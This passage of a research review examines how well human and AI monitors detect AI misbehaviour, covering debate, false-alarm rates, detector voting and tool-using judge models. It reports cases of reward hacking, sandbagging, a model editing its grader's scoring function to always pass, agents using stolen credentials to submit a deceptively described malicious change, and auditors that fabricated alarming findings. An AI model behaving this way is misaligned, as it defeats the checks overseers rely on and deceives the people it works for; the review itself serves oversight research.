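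With human judges, the harm from a single consultant has sometimes been small. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advisers. Their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one consultant and rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate. Consultancy tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports that debate improved people's accuracy, while consultancy raised only their confidence. For weaker AI judges, the effects of debate ranged from significant improvements to declines, and panels of several judges did no better overall.

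Debate gives a judge more to compare, but also more to read. Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing outputs, as in a one-round debate, and this neither helped nor hurt them significantly. A weak judge may do better if the advisers settle some of their differences first. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two AI consultants worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing for opposite sides. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average, but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. These results come from a single pair of consultants. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can get useful information from the conflict itself, while weaker ones find an agreed account easier to verify.

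*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* identifies two conditions under which an AI judge gains from a critic that challenges another model's answer. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Three of the five model pairings tested on code and logic problems met both conditions, and in those three, debate significantly improved the judge's accuracy compared with consultancy. In the other two, debate made no difference, and the judges' verification rates fell by tens of percentage points once a critic joined the discussion. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

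## When tools produce more than the monitor can read or check

A new tool gives a monitor more to read but usually no more time to read it, so reading the tool's output leaves less attention for the case itself. The monitor may overlook something in a case because it was busy with the output, or it may never reach the case because false alarms fill its queue.

### Seeing a model's workings

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a statistical model better when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway, and, with one exception, the same predicted prices. Some participants saw only the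 prediction, while others also saw how the model calculated it, by adding so many dollars per square foot, so many per bathroom, and so on. The calculation used either two of the facts or all eight.

The model explained 82% of the variation in prices, but a weakness was visible in its workings. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had. The researchers therefore ended the test with two odd one-bedroom apartments that the model priced much too high: a real one with two bathrooms and an invented one with three.

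In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the model helped on ordinary apartments. On the odd real apartment, people with the model made larger errors than people without it, and those who saw its workings made the largest errors. On the invented apartment, people who saw the workings stayed closer to the model's inflated prediction than those who didn't. The invented apartment gives a clearer comparison, because the two-fact and eight-fact models made different predictions for the real one. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, had similar results.

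The workings were accurate and contained what people needed to spot the mistake, yet people who saw them corrected it less. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The numbers may have distracted people from the odd layout. People may also have been influenced by their own guess of the model's prediction, which they had to make before seeing it and which stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. Those who knew how the model worked guessed its predictions more accurately, so on the odd apartments they had a higher guess in front of them.

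In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates with its help. Seeing the model's workings no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Both explanations fit this result, because these people had already looked at each apartment and had their own estimate in view.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing. For the odd apartments, half the participants also saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the workings still followed the inflated predictions more closely when there was no message, but the difference was no longer significant when there was one. Distraction seems to be at least part of the cause, since the harm appeared without the guesses and shrank when the message drew attention to the layout.

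Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call this information overload, but it may not take much information. The workings in the fourth experiment involved only two facts, and in the earlier experiments, showing eight facts instead of two had no strong effect on how well people caught the mistakes. A short sum may be enough to make people think about its terms instead of whether the apartment makes sense. The amount of information seemed to matter more on ordinary apartments, where people who saw the eight-fact workings made the largest errors, though the researchers noticed this only afterward.

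One remedy is to have monitors examine the case before they see the tool's output. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tried this with students who had no training in reading mammograms. They missed fewer cancers when they searched each image before seeing a tool's marks than when the marks appeared with the image, and they raised no more false alarms. But in an eye-tracking study Kunar cites, people who expected to see a tool's marks after their own search looked at less of the image than people who expected no marks.

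### Irrelevant facts and rising confidence

A tool may also report facts that are irrelevant to the case. An ideal judge would ignore them, but Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) found that people often make less extreme predictions from a relevant fact when they also receive irrelevant ones. They called this the dilution effect.

This could happen if people average pieces of evidence when they should add them up. Suppose that half of all code is faulty, and that faulty code fails a certain test four times as often as sound code. After a failed test, the odds of a fault are 4 to 1, or 80%. The monitor then learns that the programmer wrote the code on a Tuesday, which is equally likely for faulty and sound code. An ideal judge stays at 80%, but one who averages the strength of the two facts, measured in log odds, ends up at 2 to 1, or 67%. Ten such irrelevant facts would lower this to 53%.

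Whether dilution reduces accuracy depends on the decision threshold. A monitor that flags anything above 50% would still flag this code after all ten facts, but one that flags only above 75% would miss it after the first. Dilution can even help a judge who overreacts. In the example from Whitmeyer, a judge put the chance that code was sound at 62.5% when it should have been 56%, and one diluting fact would correct that estimate.

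Psychologists disagree about what causes the dilution effect. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to everyday conversation, in which people assume that whatever they are told is relevant. If so, a monitoring panel that displays irrelevant fields may cause dilution. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, conclude that irrelevant details change how well a person seems to fit a category, and that details that fit the category can reverse the effect. By that reasoning, pages of ordinary-looking activity in a log could weaken the suspicion raised by one bad line, while irrelevant but odd-looking activity could strengthen it. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* challenges the usual view that people combine the evidence badly.

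Extra information can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games. All participants saw the teams' win records and the half-time score, and half also learned the teams' names. Knowing the names made predictions less accurate but increased confidence. This may be because people who recognized a team relied on their impression of it and gave the statistics less weight.

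Extra tool output can cause trouble even if accuracy doesn't fall. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. The results suggest that people don't allow for their limited ability to use the information. If a monitor became overconfident in the same way, an overseer who sends only its doubtful cases to a second reviewer would send too few.

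*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that language models also often do better as monitors with less information. Anthropic's classifier, for example, did worse when it could also read the agent's messages and tool output. But some extra material can help. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether monitors reading records of AI agents at work could detect reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately does badly. Access to the agents' written reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. METR suspects that this is because reward hacking shows up in the agent's code, whereas the signs of sandbagging often appear only in its reasoning.

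### Ten detectors and 500 reviews

The attention that false alarms use up is easier to calculate. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, 100 are bad. A detector flags 80% of the bad cases and 5% of the good ones. The monitor reviews flagged cases in random order, has time for 500, and judges each one correctly.

The detector flags 80 bad cases and 495 good ones, 575 in all. The monitor checks 500 of these and finds about 70 of the bad cases. Suppose the overseer installs nine more detectors, each as good as the first, and the detectors' errors are independent for both good and bad cases. The number of bad cases the monitor finds then depends on how many detectors must flag a case before it goes to the monitor.

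| Rule for sending a case to the monitor | Cases flagged | Share of flagged cases that are bad | Bad cases found in 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, cases chosen at random | none | – | 5 |
| One detector | 575 | 14% | 70 |
| Any of ten | 4,072 | 2.5% | 12 |
| At least two of ten | 953 | 10% | 52 |
| At least three of ten | 214 | 47% | nearly 100 |
| All ten | 11 | nearly 100% | 11 |

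If one detector's flag is enough to send a case to the monitor, the ten together catch practically every bad case but also flag 40% of the good ones. The monitor reaches only one flagged case in eight and finds 12 bad cases, compared with 70 when it has a single detector. Adding just a second detector under this rule would cut the number found from 70 to 45. The monitor judges every case it reads correctly, so the whole loss comes from flagged cases it doesn't reach.

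If at least three detectors must go off before a case is flagged, the monitor finds nearly every bad case and has more than half its time left over. A bad case sets off eight detectors on average and a good case 0.5, so a threshold of three separates them well. Requiring all ten is about as bad as accepting any single alarm, but for the opposite reason, because all ten go off on only 11% of bad cases.

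Even under the worst rules, the monitor finds more bad cases than it would by picking cases at random, so adding the nine extra detectors is worse than using one detector but better than using none. If the monitor had time for more than about 3,260 reviews, it would find more bad cases when any of the ten detectors could flag than with a single detector. Most of these differences have little effect on overall accuracy because bad cases are so rare. If the monitor passes everything it doesn't review, accuracy is 99.7% with one detector and 99.1% when any of the ten can flag.

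### Detectors that share their mistakes

Ten detectors built on the same language model or trained on the same examples will tend to make the same mistakes. If they always give identical answers, the ten behave like one, whatever rule is used to combine them. The middle column below assumes that they all give the same answer on a random half of the cases and err independently on the rest.

| Bad cases found in 500 reviews | Independent errors | Same answer on half the cases | Identical detectors |
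|---|---|---|---|
| Any of ten | 12 | 19 | 70 |
| At least three of ten | nearly 100 | 90 | 70 |

When detectors make the same mistakes, accepting any alarm does less damage and requiring agreement helps less. In the middle column, all ten detectors miss the same ten bad cases, so no voting rule can recover them. An overseer who assumed the detectors' mistakes were independent would expect to miss almost nothing and might wrongly treat a case that raised no alarms as safe.

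The voting rule also assumes that the detectors all target the same problem. If one is built to detect deleted tests and another false claims of success, for example, a bad case may set off only one detector, and requiring three to agree would miss it. The overseer then has to treat a single alarm as enough and raise each detector's threshold for flagging. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5%, each of ten independent detectors could flag only about 0.5% of good cases. With the same sensitivity as before (a d′ of 2.49), each detector would catch about 47% of the bad cases it was built to find, down from 80%.

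### AI auditors and their false alarms

The invented detector resembles current AI auditors quite closely. On transcripts that METR's staff and contractors had checked by hand, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour at a 5% false-positive rate. METR concluded that such monitors can be useful if someone has time to review the false positives, but need significant improvement where an overseer can accept very few of them.

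In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran these tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system to solve a programming problem. It noticed that it shared code with the program grading it, and edited the scoring function so that it would always pass. Every auditor caught this. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts.

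Hall and Thompson also found that they had to sift through more false alarms as they tried to catch more of the misbehaviour. They conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

The burden of false alarms depends heavily on the base rate. In METR's hand-checked set, 62% of the transcripts contained one of the behaviours METR was looking for, because it had collected them to test monitors. Severe misbehaviour is much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found each of two kinds of severe misbehaviour in about 2% of them. If a monitor had a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 97% of its flags would be correct in METR's set, compared with about 26% at a base rate of 2%.

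An overseer can estimate how common misbehaviour is without reviewing every flag, but this requires an accurate false-alarm rate. The true share of bad cases is the share flagged minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The single detector in the example flags 5.75% of cases, which gives (5.75 − 5)/(80 − 5), or the correct 1%. If the overseer thought the false-alarm rate was 4% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 2.3%. Hall and Thompson's favourable conclusion therefore applies best to fairly common behaviour, or to auditors with a false-alarm rate measured on many harmless cases.

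Training can also make an auditor raise more false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) describe rewarding an auditing model for how concerning its findings were, or for finding behaviour the researchers had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it hadn't established. A later method that compared pairs of investigations was more reliable, but the researchers still had to include harmless models in training to keep false positives low.

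### A thousand pages of analysis

Using AI to do the reading can produce more text that also needs checking. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. One person reading at an ordinary speed would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens.

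The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The researchers tried to check the analysis by hand, but the messages and reasoning it cited were hard to interpret without a lot of context, so they had to rely to a substantial extent on the agents' account of what had happened.

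The researchers found some of the errors only later. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while making an early version of a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When asked to review the incident, another analysis agent replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning. As with the earlier shared mistakes, a second reader of the same kind gave the researchers little protection against the first reader's bias.

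METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but it also says that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Without the agents, researchers could have carefully read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts. That might have given a better estimate of how often common behaviors occurred, but it would probably have missed rare events and anything that only made sense across many transcripts.

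Stein, Brown and colleagues describe the same difficulty more generally in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. AI judges that read one record at a time miss failures that are visible only across several records, and simple auditing agents that search a whole collection don't scale to large collections.

### Alarm fatigue

Real monitors often review their 500th case less carefully than their first, as Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggested, but the monitor in the worked example does not. When most alarms are false, people respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) collects figures from several fields. In hospitals, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid, and intensive-care nurses may face as many as 350 alarms per bed per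 day. Computer security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot act on 67% of them, and report that 83% are false positives. The security figures come from Vectra AI, a security vendor with an interest in making the problem look large.

In the worst queue in the worked example, any of ten detectors can flag a case and 97.5% of flags are false, which is within the hospital range. Ignoring such alarms can be reasonable. Conklin and colleagues describe a sailor on a submarine who watches a security display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. Signs of a break-in appear in the same list as a notice about outdated printer software, and some alerts never clear because they come from the way the system was installed. The sailor learns which types of alert are almost always harmless and closes them unread. This saves time on most days, but a real attack that looks like one of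 those types will get no attention.

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even without constant interruptions. Kunar describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. This is partly because people who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and come to need stronger evidence before they report one.

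The same thing could happen to someone reviewing flagged cases. When three detectors have to agree, about half the cases in the queue are bad, and applying Wolfe's miss rates roughly would reduce the number of bad cases found from nearly 100 to about 93. With one detector, 14% are bad, and the number found would fall from 70 to about 58. When any of ten detectors can flag a case, 2.5% are bad, and the number found would fall from 12 to about 9. A rule that removes false alarms may therefore help both by shortening the queue and by keeping the reviewer alert.

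### Setting the alarm for the person who answers it

A designer who tests an automated alarm without its human operator may choose the wrong threshold. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse an alarm and its operator as a single system. They found that the best threshold for the pair can differ from the best one for the alarm alone, because frequent alarms take up the attention of an operator who has other work.

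Suppose the designer can make the single detector from the worked example flag more or less readily without changing its sensitivity. The monitor still has time for 500 reviews.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Cases flagged | Bad cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 155 | 56 |
| 4.2% | 78% | 493 | 78 |
| 5% | 80% | 575 | 70 |
| 15% | 93% | 1,578 | 29 |

The last setting has the highest hit rate and would look best to a buyer who compared detectors on that figure, but the monitor finds the fewest bad cases with it. The best setting produces about as many flags as the monitor can review. If the monitor could review 1,600 flags, the last setting would be the best of the four.

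The monitor can avoid much of this problem if the detector gives each case a suspicion score and the monitor reviews the highest-scoring cases first. Reviewing the top 500 would find about 78 bad cases, no matter how many more the detector had flagged. Much of the harm from too many alarms therefore comes from treating them all as equally urgent. Ranking is harder with ten different tools, because a score of 80 from one may not mean the same as 80 from another.

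A threshold that suits a monitor on a quiet day may also be too low on a busy one. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating how busy a submarine's crew is from the ship's own data, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels, and holding back low-value alerts when the load is high. They present this as an untested hypothesis. They also point out that a real intrusion can do the most damage when the crew is busiest, so their design lowers the threshold again whenever the submarine's outside connections leave it exposed to attack.

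## Language models that choose and operate their own tools

In most of the experiments so far, the monitor received the tool's output automatically. A language model used as a monitor often has to decide when to use a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter (which runs code and returns the result), and what input to give it. It can therefore operate the tool badly as well as misjudge the tool's output.

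### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a model is checking the claim that a company's sales grew 40%, from $3.5 million to $4.8 million. It has to decide whether it needs a tool, choose the calculator over the search engine, and enter (4.8 − 3.5)/3.5. It then has to read the output, 0.371, as 37%, and mark the claim as wrong even if 40% looked right at first.

*ToolFailBench* (2026) separately grades whether a model called a tool it didn't need, chose the right one, gave it the right inputs, and used the result. A model gets the lowest mark on the last of these if it ignores what the tool returned, for example by answering with a value from memory.

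A tool call succeeds only if every step does, so small error rates add up quickly. The table uses invented figures for a monitor that is right 75% of the time without the tool and 95% of the time when all five steps of a call succeed. The monitor calls the tool on every case, and the steps fail independently.

| Success rate of each step | All five steps succeed | Accuracy if the monitor keeps its own verdict after a failed call | Accuracy if failed calls mislead it |
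|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| 95% | 77% | 90% | 83% |
| 90% | 59% | 87% | 72% |
| 80% | 33% | 82% | 58% |

In the last column, the monitor is right only 40% of the time after a failed call, so the tool lowers its accuracy unless each step succeeds at least 91% of the time. If the monitor instead keeps its own verdict whenever a call fails, the tool raises its accuracy even when many calls fail.

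The monitor therefore needs to notice when a call has failed. A program that crashes returns an error message, but one with a wrong formula returns a number that looks as plausible as the right one. *AgentV-RL* (2026) describes a model trained to verify answers using Python code. Its calls ran successfully 88.2% of the time when its final verdict was right and 87.3% when it was wrong, so crashes can explain few of its wrong verdicts.

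### Deciding whether a tool is needed

Models often call tools that can't help them. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports a test in which every available tool was irrelevant to the question. Leading models still called one 19.8% of the time, and open-source models did so 37.5% of the time.

A tool can do harm even if the model never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They then asked the same questions with a related but useless tool available, such as one that looks up current astronomical data. In a third run, they also told the models that tools were optional and didn't limit what a model could answer.

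| Model | Correct without a tool | Correct with an unneeded tool available | How often it called the tool | Correct with the tool and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
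| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Without a tool, Flash-Lite could name the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed. With a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have limited its answers to what the tool was for. A monitor with a narrow tool, such as a detector for deleted tests, might likewise stop checking for other kinds of misconduct.

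GPT-OSS 20B lost almost nothing, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third of its answers, so the damage didn't follow size or general ability. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. The added instruction recovered most of the lost answers but also discouraged useful calls. On questions that required the tool, GPT-OSS 20B called it 72.4% of the time, down from 94.4%. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) similarly reports that prompts discouraging tool use also cut calls on hard tasks where models needed them.

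Relevant tools can be unnecessary too. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models do the same tasks without a tool, with a tool they had to use, and with a tool they could choose to use. In one task, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B described 500 people, products and other things that users had mentioned in real chats. Web search improved 44% of the descriptions that had been poor or middling without it, but worsened 32% of those that had been good. Regression to the mean probably explains some of both changes.

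On factual questions based on real users' requests, requiring the same model to search on every question lowered its average score from 0.53 to 0.45. When the model could choose whether to search, it searched on 38% of the questions and scored 0.57.

The models' choices were still far from perfect. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on the description task without search, 0.86 when required to search and 0.85 when it chose whether to search. Picking the better of its answers with and without search in hindsight would have given 0.94. No real method of choosing could reach that figure, because picking in hindsight also benefits from every lucky score.

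### More tools to choose from

A longer list of tools makes it harder to pick the right one. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on choosing tools from large libraries. It measured F1, a score that is high only if the model picks most of the right tools and few wrong ones. When the library grew from 4,000 tools to 8,000, F1 fell from 0.496 to 0.415 for a simple retrieval method and from 0.573 to 0.520 for a method that searched over several turns.

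Part of the problem is that large libraries contain many near-duplicates. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that going from 100 scientific tools to 500 didn't reliably help and sometimes lowered accuracy. It attributes this to similar tools that crowd the right one out of the search results and are hard to tell apart once found, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions.

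Few monitors will have thousands of tools. *TimeART* (2026) tested a more realistic range, using questions about data that change over time, and found that extra tools helped only the model that had learned what each tool could do. That model, TimeART's own, scored 48.5 with five tools and 57.1 with 21. Qwen3-8B, which had not had this training, fell from 43.5 to 40.3.

Length may account for some of the harm, since tool descriptions add to the text a model has to read. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a set-up in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before any work began.

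Results from ordinary use are harder to interpret. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did much worse on computer tasks that came with many tools. But those tasks were harder than the others even without tools, so the number of tools may not be the cause.

### Do small models gain less?

In *Toolformer* (2023), an early study of models that learn to use them, Schick and colleagues found that very small language models gained almost nothing from tools. More recent small models can gain a great deal. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine models searched a codebase for the code relevant to a task, either with ordinary text search alone or with added tools that describe the code's structure.

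Seven of the nine models improved, and smaller ones generally improved more. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters gained on average 15 percentage points more than the 32-billion-parameter version in how often the right file was among the model's top five. But the 4-billion-parameter model with the tools did not match the 32-billion-parameter model without them.

The experiment also included a placebo, in which the added tools returned random output. Most models did about as well with the placebo as with text search alone, but the main score fell by 0.020 for the smallest Qwen3 model and by 0.044 for a small Gemma model. These two models apparently could not recognize useless output well enough to ignore it. The losses were small, though, and bad output lowered small models' scores by less than good output raised them.

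Small models have more to gain from tools but are worse at operating them. *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (2025) measured how often Bulgarian-language models made the correct tool call. Before special training, models with 2.6, 9 and 27 billion parameters succeeded 50%, 78% and 87% of the time. After training, they succeeded 79%, 87% and 88% of the time, which cut the gap between the smallest and largest models from 37 percentage points to 9.

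In tests by Wu and colleagues, tools helped the small model Llama-3.2-3B on one task and hurt it on another. Web search raised its score on a set of short factual questions from 0.17 to 0.65. A calculator made it less accurate on 1,319 word problems with large numbers, correcting 10 of its answers but spoiling 219 that had been right. On 1,000 problems that required squaring a long number, it got none right with or without the calculator, while four larger models solved nearly all of them with it.

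A calculator is more exact than a search engine, so the difference probably comes from how the model has to use it. The model can often search with the question itself, but to use a calculator it has to write a valid formula and then build its answer around the result. Some of the failure may also come from the software that passed calls and results between this model and the calculator.

Tool use doesn't always change steadily with model size. *Lomekwi* (2026) tested whether models would discover a useful tool. Small models looked for one because they had no alternative, and large models did so as a precaution. Mid-sized models often gave up the search and attempted the task unaided, although they couldn't do it. Auditing agents can also leave useful tools unused.

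### When code replaces reasoning

A tool can improve a model's answers while weakening the reasoning behind them. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models, with and without a code interpreter, on 1,000 competition mathematics problems selected because code would be useful but not enough by itself. On average, the interpreter raised the share of correct answers from 37.8% to 43.3%.

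The researchers then had GPT-5 judge, on problems with correct answers, which version of each model had reasoned with fewer errors. For five of the seven models, it was the version without the interpreter. Solutions written with the interpreter also left out slightly more of the steps in the reference solutions (48.8% compared with 46.2%). A typical fault was to try many numbers and treat the pattern as proof. The reasoning gap generally grew as models called the interpreter more, though harder problems may have caused both the extra calls and the weaker reasoning.

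GPT-5 preferred the reasoning with the interpreter to the reasoning without it for only two models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. These models also gained the most accuracy from the interpreter, 19.3 and 12.5 points respectively.

If a monitor only has to give a verdict, a more accurate verdict is an improvement even when the argument for it is worse. The danger is greater when a tool can check only part of the question. A monitor that runs a program on ten inputs and gets correct outputs may approve the program without reading the code that handles other inputs.

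### Judges with web search and code

Judge models are language models that grade or compare other models' outputs, which is similar to monitoring. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how judges can use tools to get facts they lack, find evidence in logs or tables, and test an answer by running it.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave such tools to several existing judges in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* Each judge had to pick the better of two answers to the same request. One tool split an answer into separate facts and checked each by web search, a second ran code, and a third used code to check mathematics.

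To avoid unnecessary tool use, the system had a model answer questions about the text before any tool ran, such as whether running code might help. If no tool seemed useful for either of the two answers being judged, the system returned the original judge's verdict. If a tool seemed useful for only one of them, the system returned that verdict half the time.

| Task | Judge | Agreement with the correct choice, without tools | With tools |
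|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

The tools' measured gain on factual answers depended heavily on the prompt they were compared against. A better prompt alone raised GPT-4o from 63% to 78%, and the tools then added only two points. An overseer who compared the tools with the simple prompt would credit them with a gain that better instructions could mostly have achieved more simply.

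The gain in programming is more impressive, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. Every wrong solution came from GPT-4, and the judges may have preferred its style to that of the correct solutions. Running the code gave them evidence that didn't depend on style.

On 116 hard mathematics problems, the tools helped some judges, but agreement was still only about 56%, and the judge with the detailed prompt did better without the tools. On another mathematics benchmark, the system with tools did better than the judge with the detailed prompt.

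The clearest harm came on simple programming tasks, where judges based on GPT-4-class models were already right more than 97% of the time and the tools lowered agreement by up to nine points. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running code added noise. Under the earlier condition for harm, even a little noise can lower accuracy. If errors are independent and a tool is right 90% of the time, a judge that is right 97% of the time loses accuracy unless it accepts correct results at least 3.6 times as readily as wrong ones.

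On general chat and safety tasks, which the tools weren't designed for, agreement fell by less than two points. The drop was small in large part because of the safeguard, since the system returned the original verdict in 73.9% of these cases. The whole loss must have come from the remaining 26.1%, so a fall of two points overall would mean a fall of nearly eight points where the tools ran.

The researchers also read 30 cases that the system got wrong. In nine, it had chosen the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the better answer was a refusal to help with something unsafe. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools, so in most cases the tools had failed to fix an existing error.

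### Training judges to use tools

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether judges could learn to use a code interpreter. They trained small Qwen3 models on about 26,000 comparisons and called the result TIR-Judge. The model received the full reward only if its verdict was right, its code ran without errors and it called the interpreter at most three times. On safety and general helpfulness questions, it also had to avoid using the interpreter.

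The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge picked the better answer. The trained model is a version that learned without examples from a stronger model.

| Task | Qwen3-8B alone | With code, untrained | With code, trained | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 84.0% |
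| Broader instructions (IFBench) | 61.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Programming (CodeJudgeBench) | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% | 66.5% | 66.3% |
| General (RewardBench) | 87.0% | 86.2% | 89.1% | 93.4% | 90.1% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B became more accurate with the interpreter where code could settle the question, and less accurate on broader instructions, many of which no program can check. It also became less accurate on programming, where running code ought to help. Syntax and formatting errors together affected only about 6% of the untrained model's executions, so most of the lost accuracy must have come from choosing the wrong things to test or misinterpreting the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stronger model, mostly avoided the large losses but gained little outside tasks that code could check.

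Training turned the losses into gains. A smaller model with 4 billion parameters improved even more on programming. It scored 34.5% without code, 29.2% with code before training, and 70.8% after training. The training also taught the models to judge, so not all of the improvement came from the tool. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained another version on the same data without code. The version with code did better on reasoning and instructions, while the one without it did slightly better on chat and safety. In *AgentV-RL*, a structured checking procedure improved the verifier considerably, and adding Python improved it further.

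One of the TIR-Judge examples shows why code helps. Two models had to write a letter entirely in capitals, using the letter O at least 40 times. Working without code, Qwen3-8B counted 23 Os in the first response and 20 in the second, but chose the second, saying it had more. The trained judge wrote a few lines of code, which counted 58 and 60. The code also showed that only the first response was entirely in capitals, so the judge chose that one.

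### A small verifier that beats a larger one

*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that tools can make up for a monitor's weakness. It used small language models to choose an answer to a mathematics problem from 64 proposed solutions. One small model turned each solution's calculations into code and ran it, and the system discarded solutions that failed this check. A second model, the verifier, scored the rest, and the system chose the answer whose solutions had the highest combined score.

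On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, a 1-billion-parameter verifier with this check chose better than an 8-billion-parameter verifier without it. The check also ran on a 1-billion-parameter model, and the extra code added only about 14% overhead to verification. Larger verifiers also benefited, but less.

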